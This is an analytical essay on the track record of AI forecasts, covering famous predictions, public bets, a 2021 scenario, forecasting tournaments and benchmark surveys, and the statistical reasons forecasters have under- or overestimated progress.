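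A public prediction is worth checking if it has a known date, its wording can be traced to the speaker, and it concerns a capability whose arrival can be dated. Two of the most quoted examples don't meet these criteria. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who lost to an MIT chess program in 1967, is said to have predicted in 1965 that no computer would ever play good chess. He had actually written that the programs of the time couldn't play even amateur chess, which was true. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. No such machine appeared, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

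### Too low: games and driving

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a generally intelligent program would beat every human at chess, and that such a program might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, but on May 11, 1997, it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*.

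Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told *The New York Times*. The result lowered his opinion of chess without raising his opinion of machines. Language models changed his view of machines, and in 2023 he told an interviewer that their progress was undermining some of his deepest beliefs about the mind.

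After Deep Blue's victory, attention moved to Go, which has too many possible moves for a computer to search them all. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told *The New York Times* in July 1997 that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, about 19 years later, in March 2016.

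In the same article, David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute-force search was useless for Go and that a program would have to play more like a person. He was largely right, because AlphaGo used neural networks to pick a few promising moves and searched only those. In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, correctly predicted that a machine could beat the best Go players within ten years, but he wrongly expected it to do so mainly by brute force. By then there was already some evidence against Hut's estimate, since *Scientific American*'s "Silicon Smackdown" reported that a new algorithm could take on strong human players.

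In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of what computers would struggle to do. They argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. In October 2020, its sister company Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they wrongly assumed that somebody would have to, when engineers could train the software on examples instead.

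### Too low: three wagers

People who make a bet have to agree on its terms, so a bet is easier to score than a remark in an interview. But an even-odds bet shows only which side of 50% each person is on, not whether they have mild doubts or are nearly certain.

In June 2022, the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and a lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it would often put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander thought a few months of research would fix such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that the problems reflected a fundamental deficiency in AI systems, and that solving them might require human-level intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get three of them right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

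| Date | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 of 5 | Professional image raters |
| January 2024 | 2 of 5 | Professional image raters |
| December 2024 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's judge |

These results come from Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He had declared victory in September 2022 but withdrew the claim after the raters disagreed. The bet's outcome reflects only that Vitor was too pessimistic, but Alexander's original guess of a few months was also too short by at least two years.

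According to Alexander's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained about the premature announcement and a small change in the terms. Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he disputed the larger suggestion that AI had mastered building a whole from its parts. He also suspected that the models had seen the prompts before. Alexander answered that the winning model did just as well on new prompts of similar difficulty, but he had already reported that it failed on a much more complicated one. Five prompts can show that AI passed the test Vitor accepted, but they can't settle whether it has mastered the broader skill Marcus was asking about.

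AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu lost a bet, offered in 2022 at even odds, that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?*, the milestones included a score above 80% on every MMLU subject, a score above 90% on MATH, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Barnett conceded in 2023, nearly three years early, because he thought they would very likely lose. According to an explanation on the bet's prediction-market page, they lost because their timelines were too long and they failed to extrapolate. Past trends already implied that they would lose unless progress slowed sharply.

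In January 2023, before he conceded that bet, Barnett took the optimistic side of another, against the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan had given ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett will win $500 if, by January 30, 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams, taking each exam once. Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

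About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 73 on the same exam, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He didn't concede the bet because he thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett graded a separate attempt at 66, also an A, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

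One possible explanation was that GPT-4 had seen the exam and Caplan's published answers, so Caplan gave it an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

Caplan had won 24 public bets in a row before this one. Betting against dramatic change is usually a good strategy, but as a reader of *AI Bet!* pointed out, anyone who always bets this way will miss every transformative technology. Caplan could have avoided the error by also looking at the trend. Ten years earlier, as Barnett noted, language software could rarely write a coherent answer to an exam question, so even a D was evidence of very fast progress.

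### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The dates in Patel's earlier forecasts haven't arrived, although his reversal in November 2026 is often grouped with failed predictions. In June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He argued that language models couldn't build up experience as an employee does, and he saw no obvious way to fix this within a few years. He was still "moderately bearish in the short term" that December, in the subtitle of *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

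Eleven months later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel argues that mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mostly want to know which changes make training more efficient or models more capable. Persistent search through many ideas, which AI now does well in mathematics, may therefore be worth even more in AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his earlier argument that AI's inability to learn on the job makes it less productive at work. His June 2025 forecast may still prove right about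 ordinary offices even if it was wrong about how soon AI could speed up its own development.

Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel they expected AI to be able to handle somebody's taxes by the end of 2026, including chasing missing invoices by email. Patel said he would bet against it.

### Too high: from chess champions to driverless cars

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion 29 years after that deadline. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do all human work.

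Simon made the same kind of error in his chess prediction and his 1965 claim about "any work," but only the chess prediction had a definite endpoint. Each improvement in computer chess showed up in results against human players. "Any work" includes thousands of different tasks, many of them physical, so success at one is weak evidence of how many remain.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both dates have passed, and an article listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.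 Reading scans is only part of the job, so even a correct forecast about image analysis would not have justified his advice to stop training radiologists.

Predictions about driverless cars were repeatedly too optimistic. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, using a small number of cars in Austin with an employee in each.

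Brin's forecast was about three years too early if the Phoenix service counts, and off by much more if "ordinary people" means people outside a few cities. Levy and Murnane had been too pessimistic about the same technology, since cars could turn across traffic sooner than the two had imagined. But companies took far longer than Brin or Musk had promised to make the cars safe enough to run without a driver and then put them into service.

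### Too high: coding and agents in 2025

Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The prediction is hard to score because he didn't specify a test, but AI Forecast Ledger, which grades widely publicised forecasts, counts it as a miss.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judged that the first prediction had not come true by September. Amodei later said that the 90% figure did hold for much of the code written inside Anthropic. If so, his forecast was much closer to what AI could do than to what programmers generally used it for.

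In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". His colleague Kevin Weil gave the examples of booking hotel rooms and filling in forms. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. Agents were good at programming, but nothing comparable existed for other work. ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an option from a menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had made too many bold predictions and suggested "the Decade of the Agent" instead.

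Altman's forecast is hard to disprove because "may" allows for failure. Most readers would still have taken it to mean that he thought success was likely, and in that sense the forecast was too early. Newport was too pessimistic when he wrote that nobody knew how to build digital employees. According to Patel, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Other companies have had more trouble. Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on agents, according to a report listed in *The Wire*.

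Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI leaders promise within six months arrives within six to 18 months. This fits Altman's forecast reasonably well if the output of AI companies counts, but it doesn't fit the older promises about cars. Software companies can put a better model into use within days, while a robotaxi service needs vehicles, permits and a safety record in each city.

### A scenario written in 2021

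Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a plausible account of each year through 2026, building each on the one before. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results with him and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

| Subject | The scenario | What happened |
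|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | Over $100 million by 2023 | Correct |
| US limits on chips for China | 2024 | 2022 |
| Larger models in 2024 | None substantially larger | Companies trained some |
| Chip shortage | Eases in 2024 | Continued |
| AI agents | Useful by 2025 | Broadly correct |
| AI propaganda | Splits the internet into political camps | Much smaller visible effect |
| Regular chatbot users in 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Billions, by Kokotajlo's count |
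| Economic growth from AI by 2026 | None | Correct, by Kokotajlo's account |

He predicted unusually well how models would improve. He expected developers to stop relying on size alone and to let models write notes to themselves, search the web and work in groups that checked each other's answers. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble today's agent systems. He made these predictions by asking, for each new ability, what people would obviously try next. He says that getting the exact years right was partly luck.

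Kokotajlo was right about agents, but partly for the wrong reason. His scenario had companies training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other, but companies instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He also imagined assistants that played video games with their users. He now says he would have dropped that idea if he had done a rough calculation, because processing the images is expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

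Kokotajlo overestimated chip factories and propaganda and underestimated chatbot use. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo replied that factories were only one example, and that he had not predicted humanoid robots or self-driving cars. This is a defense against the charge of general overoptimism, but he was too cautious in leaving out self-driving cars.

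The scenario can't be scored exactly, because it gave few numbers and no probabilities, and Kokotajlo helped to judge his own work. People also remember it because so much of it came true, and few would now reread a 2021 scenario that had gone badly wrong. It is strong evidence that somebody could foresee the main developments from public information, but much weaker evidence that Kokotajlo's current forecasts are right. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

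### Tasks and occupations

If dismissals tend to fail on narrow tasks and bold claims on whole occupations, the predictions should divide by subject.

| Speaker and year | Subject | Scope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Chess | One task | Too high |
| Simon, 1965 | Any human work | All occupations | Too high |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Chess | One task | Too low |
| Hut, 1997 | Go | One task | Too low |
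| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Turning across traffic | One task | Too low |
| Hinton, 2016 | Radiology | One occupation | Too high |
| Musk, 2019 | Robotaxis | One occupation | Too high |
| Alexander, 2022 | Detailed image prompts | One task | Too high |
| Vitor, 2022 | Detailed image prompts | One task | Too low |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Mostly benchmarks | Several tasks | Too low |
| Caplan, 2023 | Economics exams | One task | Too low |
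| Musk, 2024 | Being smarter than anyone | Everything | Too high |
| Amodei, 2025 | Writing code | Much of an occupation | Too high |
| Altman, 2025 | Working as an employee | Many occupations | Too high |

All six predictions that were too low concern tasks, while six of the eight that were too high concern something much broader. The other two, Simon and Newell's on chess and Alexander's on images, concern narrow tasks with clear tests, so narrowness does not guarantee an early result. Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is a different kind of exception because it was bold and fairly broad but correct.

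Much of the pattern arises because a single successful system is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do a task, while a prediction that AI will do the work of an occupation comes true only if AI can do nearly all of its tasks. Suppose a job has twenty tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each one by a certain date. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can do all twenty is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. The true figure would be higher, because real tasks are not independent and one better model may improve many of them at once. Even so, a forecaster who is right about each task can still predict far too early a date for the whole job.

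Claims about occupations also tend to confuse what AI can do with whether employers will adopt it. Employers may keep radiologists because of the law, patients' wishes or work that doesn't involve scans, even where AI reads the scans better. The pattern therefore suggests that employers will keep human workers longer than enthusiasts expect, but it is poor evidence that AI can't do the work.

The writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, has an open bet that no US occupational category will lose half its jobs by February 14, 2029. To win, he also needs several other conditions to hold. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, would give him about a 60% chance of winning, provided the categories are not so small that one could halve by chance. But Kling expects many or all of deBoer's conditions to fail over six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win the bet despite underestimating the technology,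 as Caplan might have done with a shorter bet.

### Why famous quotations can't give an error rate

By September 4, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 predictions on its list. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true, and the other four had overestimated AI. Todd examined forecasts from roughly the last 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, whereas the Ledger's list alone would suggest that people greatly overestimate it.

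The difference comes mostly from whose predictions they chose. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, many of them made by executives with products to sell. Todd looked mainly at numerical forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public. One success in five settled predictions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72% for the true success rate, and the real uncertainty is greater because the five are not a random sample.

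The same problem affects the table of 14 predictions, which contains only errors because people remember errors. A sceptic who says in January that AI won't replace accountants by December will usually be right, but people rarely quote such predictions a year later. They also forget overestimates that no famous person made. Few people who remember that Vitor lost the image wager also remember that users of a prediction market gave AI a 62% chance of passing the test by the end of 2023, when it could still manage only two of the five prompts.

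## Is the underestimation systematic?

Forecasts of benchmark scores made since 2021 have been too low more often than too high. In five sets of forecasts covering 17 outcomes, 14 beat the forecast. A result this lopsided would rarely occur by chance if the outcomes were independent, but many of them had the same cause, so the count is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The evidence is also much stronger for some quantities and groups than for others.

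### Counting the misses

| Forecasts | Outcomes | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, for June 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| Steinhardt's own, for June 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| Domain experts in the 2022 tournament | 4 | 4 |
| AI Digest survey, for December 2025 | 5 | 4 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for the end of 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The tournament's four outcomes include the Olympiad gold medal, which the Forecasting Research Institute groups with the benchmarks. The panel's two outcomes are FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. The record scores on both are already above the median forecast, and because a record can't fall, they will still be above it when the year ends.

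If the medians were sound and the outcomes independent, 14 or more of the 17 outcomes would land above the median about one time in 157. But two of the 14 were almost ties, with FrontierMath at 40.7% against a forecast of 40% and RE-Bench at 1.13 against 1.1. If both had landed just below the forecast, the count would have been 12, and a count of 12 or more would happen by chance about one time in 14.

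Prieto found the same tendency in the Metaculus AI Progress tournament. Results on benchmark questions fell at higher percentiles of the forecasts than results on questions about computing power or paper counts, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. This comparison also treats the questions as independent.

### Four misses or one?

The tournament's four outcomes show how much independence matters. If they are independent, all four land above an unbiased median 1 time in 16.

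A single cause, such as a general improvement in language models, could instead move all four. If the improvement is faster than expected, all four land above the median, and if it is slower, all four land below. The chance that all four land above is then 1 in 2, so the four misses are hardly better evidence of bias than one would be. The true chance is probably between this and the 1 in 16 for independent results. If there is a 50% chance that one cause moved all four and a 50% chance that they were independent, the chance of four out of four is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16, or about 28%.

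Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, 2025) tested six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some methods first predict a single number summarising a model's results on many benchmarks, which makes sense only if those results move together.

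A more cautious test counts each of the five sets of forecasts as one observation. Most outcomes beat the median forecast in four sets, and Steinhardt's own forecasts split evenly. Leaving out the tie, all four sets would lean that way by luck 1 time in 16. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, and even these sets aren't fully independent. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

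### The choice of questions

People tend to write forecasting questions about fields that are advancing, so a collection of these questions will exaggerate how fast AI is improving overall. That doesn't explain why forecasts for those questions were too low, because forecasters could see which benchmarks the organisers had chosen and could have raised their forecasts accordingly. The 2022 tournament also asked about green hydrogen and carbon capture, two other technologies that people expected to advance, and those forecasts were too high.

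The choice of benchmarks distorts the size of the errors. Researchers build benchmarks out of tasks that current systems fail, so scores start low, and the record can only rise. When forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, the record was 6.9%, so their forecast could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. The average error in points will therefore lean towards underestimation even when forecasters are unbiased. Counting how many outcomes exceeded the median forecast avoids this problem, because a well-calibrated median has an even chance of being too low, however lopsided the range of possible errors.

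### Scores as targets

Once a benchmark is published, companies can train their models to do well on it. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In one of their examples, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score. In another, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking of chatbots. They also point out that independent tests often produce much lower scores than developers report.

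*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of memorisation. Given only a bug's description, models correctly name the file that contains it far more often for the software projects in SWE-bench than for other projects. The review also cites an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions have the wrong answer marked as correct.

Even if companies trained for the test, a forecast that was too low is still an error, because forecasters were predicting scores and knew that companies compete on them. They may have misjudged the companies' effort rather than the models' ability. But if training for the test explained most of the pattern, scores on the most popular benchmarks should have exceeded their forecasts by the most. On SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model, the score at the end of 2025 was seven points below the median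 forecast.

Scores on problems that no model could have trained on are better evidence of ability. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, and its officials certified Gemini Deep Think's score in 2025. Forecasts of that result were among the worst misses in the 2022 tournament, so inflated scores can't fully explain the underestimation.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, is a less certain case. Margondai and colleagues report that the best systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report scores of about 85% by February 2026, but aren't sure whether the gain reflects better reasoning or better methods for this kind of puzzle.

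### Changes in the measure

A forecast can also look wrong because the measure has changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. Seven of them had results under both the first version of METR's time horizon and its replacement, version 1.1. If one system's horizon was twice as long as another's under the first version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long under version 1.1.

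The difference grows over several doublings. If a forecaster correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old scale, the same progress would appear as roughly a twelvefold rise on the new one, and the forecast would look too low. Seven systems are too few to measure this precisely, and Costa's 95% interval runs from about eightfold to eighteenfold. None of the 17 outcomes in the count is a time horizon, so this change doesn't affect them. However, the maintainers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks while the forecasts were open.

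The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence is equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 results share any flaws in the set of tasks they all rely on, though they may well be right. Forecasts based on computing power have even less support, because only seven systems had both a public estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon.

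Costa chose the 62 systems for the analysis, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. The audit recommends that forecasters state which version of a benchmark they mean, what tools and how much computing power the system may use, and how far their sources depend on one another.

### Memorable failures

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade" and cites Steinhardt's contest as evidence. It says forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up for 2023. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low, but Steinhardt and Metaculus both came close that year. When writers keep citing the same few failures, there can seem to be more evidence of underestimation than there is.

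Overestimates get less attention than underestimates of the same size. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the forecast was 37.8 points too high. The famous forecast for MATH was 37.6 points too low. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first forecast was one person's guess and the MATH forecast combined the forecasts of dozens of people.

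Complete lists of predictions avoid this kind of selection. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades every forecast in an annual review of the field. Of 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 partly came true and 20 failed. But most were predictions that something unusual would happen within a year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Such a prediction can fail only by being too bold, so the list can't reveal a tendency to underestimate.

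Tournaments and surveys are better tests of whether experts systematically underestimate AI, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and the forecasts can turn out too high or too low.

### One success is enough

Most benchmark questions depend on the best score any system achieves, and a milestone counts as reached when one system first does the task. A forecaster who pictures an ordinary product working reliably will give a later date. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which the time horizon at 80% reliability is about a quarter of the horizon at 50%. If horizons double every seven months, reaching 80% reliability on the same tasks takes two more doublings, or 14 months.

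If other abilities behave similarly, a stricter standard would reduce many of the errors by about a year. That would eliminate some of the small errors, but not the three-year error on MATH. The stricter standard matters even less for famous open problems in mathematics, because a correct proof has to be found only once. The expert panel was also forecasting the 80% horizon, and by May the record was already close to the panel's median forecast for the end of the year.

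Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys estimated when a task would become feasible, so the first demonstration is a strict test of their forecasts.

### An unusual five years

Forecasters may have been reasonable but unlucky to be working during a period of exceptional progress. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this ability rose by 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended the old trend in mid-2024 would have predicted far too little progress without making any obvious mistake.

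Earlier forecasts don't consistently underestimate AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, noted that its forecasts for the following decade would test the experts' accuracy. Those forecasts erred in both directions.

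Since 2021, the size of forecasting errors has varied with the pace of progress. Forecasts for 2022 were much too low, several for 2023 were close, and AI Digest's for 2025 were mostly close. Many forecasts for 2026 were again too low. This looks more like forecasters reacting late to each acceleration than like constant pessimism. If so, they could overestimate capabilities when progress slows.

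However, the acceleration that began in 2024 can't explain the misses of 2022. Forecasters have failed to predict at least two separate jumps, and each time they had thought a jump that large was unlikely. Five years of data is too little to tell whether that was bad judgment or bad luck.

### What people underestimate

| Quantity | Usual error | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | 17 medians | 14 results were higher |
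| Milestones in language, code and mathematics | Too late | Famous open problem solved by 2054 | 2026 |
| Physical milestones | Too early | Laundry folded as well as by a person by 2022 | Not yet |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | Too low | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Slightly too low | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on jobs and economic output | About right | Little | Little |
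| Americans naming technology as the top problem | Too high | 2% | 0.6% |

Only the first two rows draw on a wide range of questions; the others each rest on one or a few. The revenue result might also differ over another period. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts of economic indicators were, if anything, slightly too high.

Forecasts of dangerous abilities were mixed. AI Digest's respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would score. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that models would invent new threats, but they didn't expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 probably gives such help.

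AI can progress quickly on benchmarks and still have little effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial still shows why surveys that ask workers how much AI helps them are weak evidence of its effect on output.

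### Who underestimates it

Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain why the experts did better, though it could affect the count of misses. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios can be multiplied together, and they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The evidence is closer to a single ratio, about 3 to 1, if one cause drove all four outcomes.

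The superforecasters' disadvantage may also have been temporary, since it has nearly vanished on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The public has usually expected less progress than either the experts or the superforecasters.

Company leaders, by contrast, have mostly overestimated AI progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, they publicly predict much faster progress than the panel's experts do. But leaders who expect slow progress have less reason to publicize their views, and Todd found that what company leaders promised often did happen, just later than they had said.

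There is good evidence that superforecasters and the public have underestimated benchmark scores and milestones in language, code and mathematics since 2021. The evidence that AI experts did the same is weaker, because their errors were smaller and Grace and colleagues found that their forecasts varied so widely that a typical expert is hard to define. The evidence doesn't support a general tendency to underestimate AI in forecasts about robots, public concern or the wider economy.

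### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament will show whether the errors extend beyond benchmarks. They cover the share of American economic output that comes from software and information services, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the cost of the most expensive AI training run. Both groups' median forecasts of that cost for 2030 were under $200 million, which is very likely too low, since training costs had already passed $100 million by 2023.

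On the question about Nick Bostrom and AGI, the experts gave a 9% chance of a yes and the superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would be almost no evidence, because it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

Murphy and colleagues report three forecasts for 2030 that depend more on adoption. The panel's median expert expects that AI will use 7% of America's electricity and assist with 18% of working hours, and that 15% of adults will use it for companionship daily. If all three forecasts turn out too low, a single cause could again be responsible, such as unexpectedly cheap and capable models. A mixed result would be more informative, because it would show which effects of AI people misjudge even when they are right about the technology.

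## Why do informed people forecast too low?

Several forecasters have explained their own errors. Some drew a straight line through scores that follow a curve, some chose a rate between two possible trends, and some started from figures that were already out of date. New training methods also made progress faster than earlier trends implied. The evidence for these four causes is good, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Three other explanations are plausible but have only indirect support: that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, that experienced forecasters predict little change out of habit, and that forecasters' reputations suffer more from bold mistakes than from cautious ones.

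### Reading a curve as a line

A benchmark score must stay between 0% and 100%, so it tends to rise slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) used this S-shape to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In its formula, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is proportional to the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the odds therefore double at regular intervals.

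If the best score on a new benchmark is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and the odds double every three months, they will reach 16 to 49 after a year, a score of about 25%. A forecaster who watches the score for one quarter and extends a straight line will expect about 10%.

| Time | Score if the odds keep doubling | Straight line through the first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 3 months | 4% | 4% |
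| 6 months | 8% | 6% |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 18 months | 57% | 14% |
| 2 years | 84% | 17% |

The same mistake can also produce overestimates. A line drawn through the steep part of this curve passes 100% soon after the two-year mark. With AI, the mistake usually produces underestimates because scores on new benchmarks start near the bottom.

Todd gives this as one reason his 2025 forecasts were low. But some respondents to AI Digest's survey did reason from the S-shape when they forecast SWE-bench Verified, and the group's forecast was seven points too high. The mistake is real, but nobody has measured how common it is.

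It also can't explain the miss on MATH. The forecast rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in ten months would have roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, which is respectable growth, but the odds actually rose about fourteenfold. When nearly every score is close to zero, it is hard to tell how fast the odds are growing or how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

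### Choosing between two trends

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. If it doubled every seven months, as it had over the long run, it would reach about 16 hours in a year. If it doubled every four months, as more recent results suggested, it would reach about 40 hours.

Forecasters who can't tell which of two trends will hold often pick something in between. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had been assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months, exactly halfway between the two trends, which gives about 23 hours. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was around 40. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway too.

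This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. If the two trends are equally likely, a forecast between them avoids the biggest errors, and over time such forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. The forecast was too low this time because the faster trend lasted. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project attributed the change partly to new models and partly to METR's revised measure, which showed faster growth than the old one.

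Even a doubling time of four months may have been too long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, which would turn five hours into 50 within a year. Todd also admits that he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

The evidence for this cause is good, because the forecasters published their numbers and their reasons. It is weaker evidence of bias, because everyone who split the difference in 2025 was making the same guess about the same trend.

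### Leaving out new methods

A trend line already includes ordinary innovation, because past improvements helped produce it. It becomes inaccurate when a new method changes the rate of progress. The most likely example is the combination of reasoning models with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

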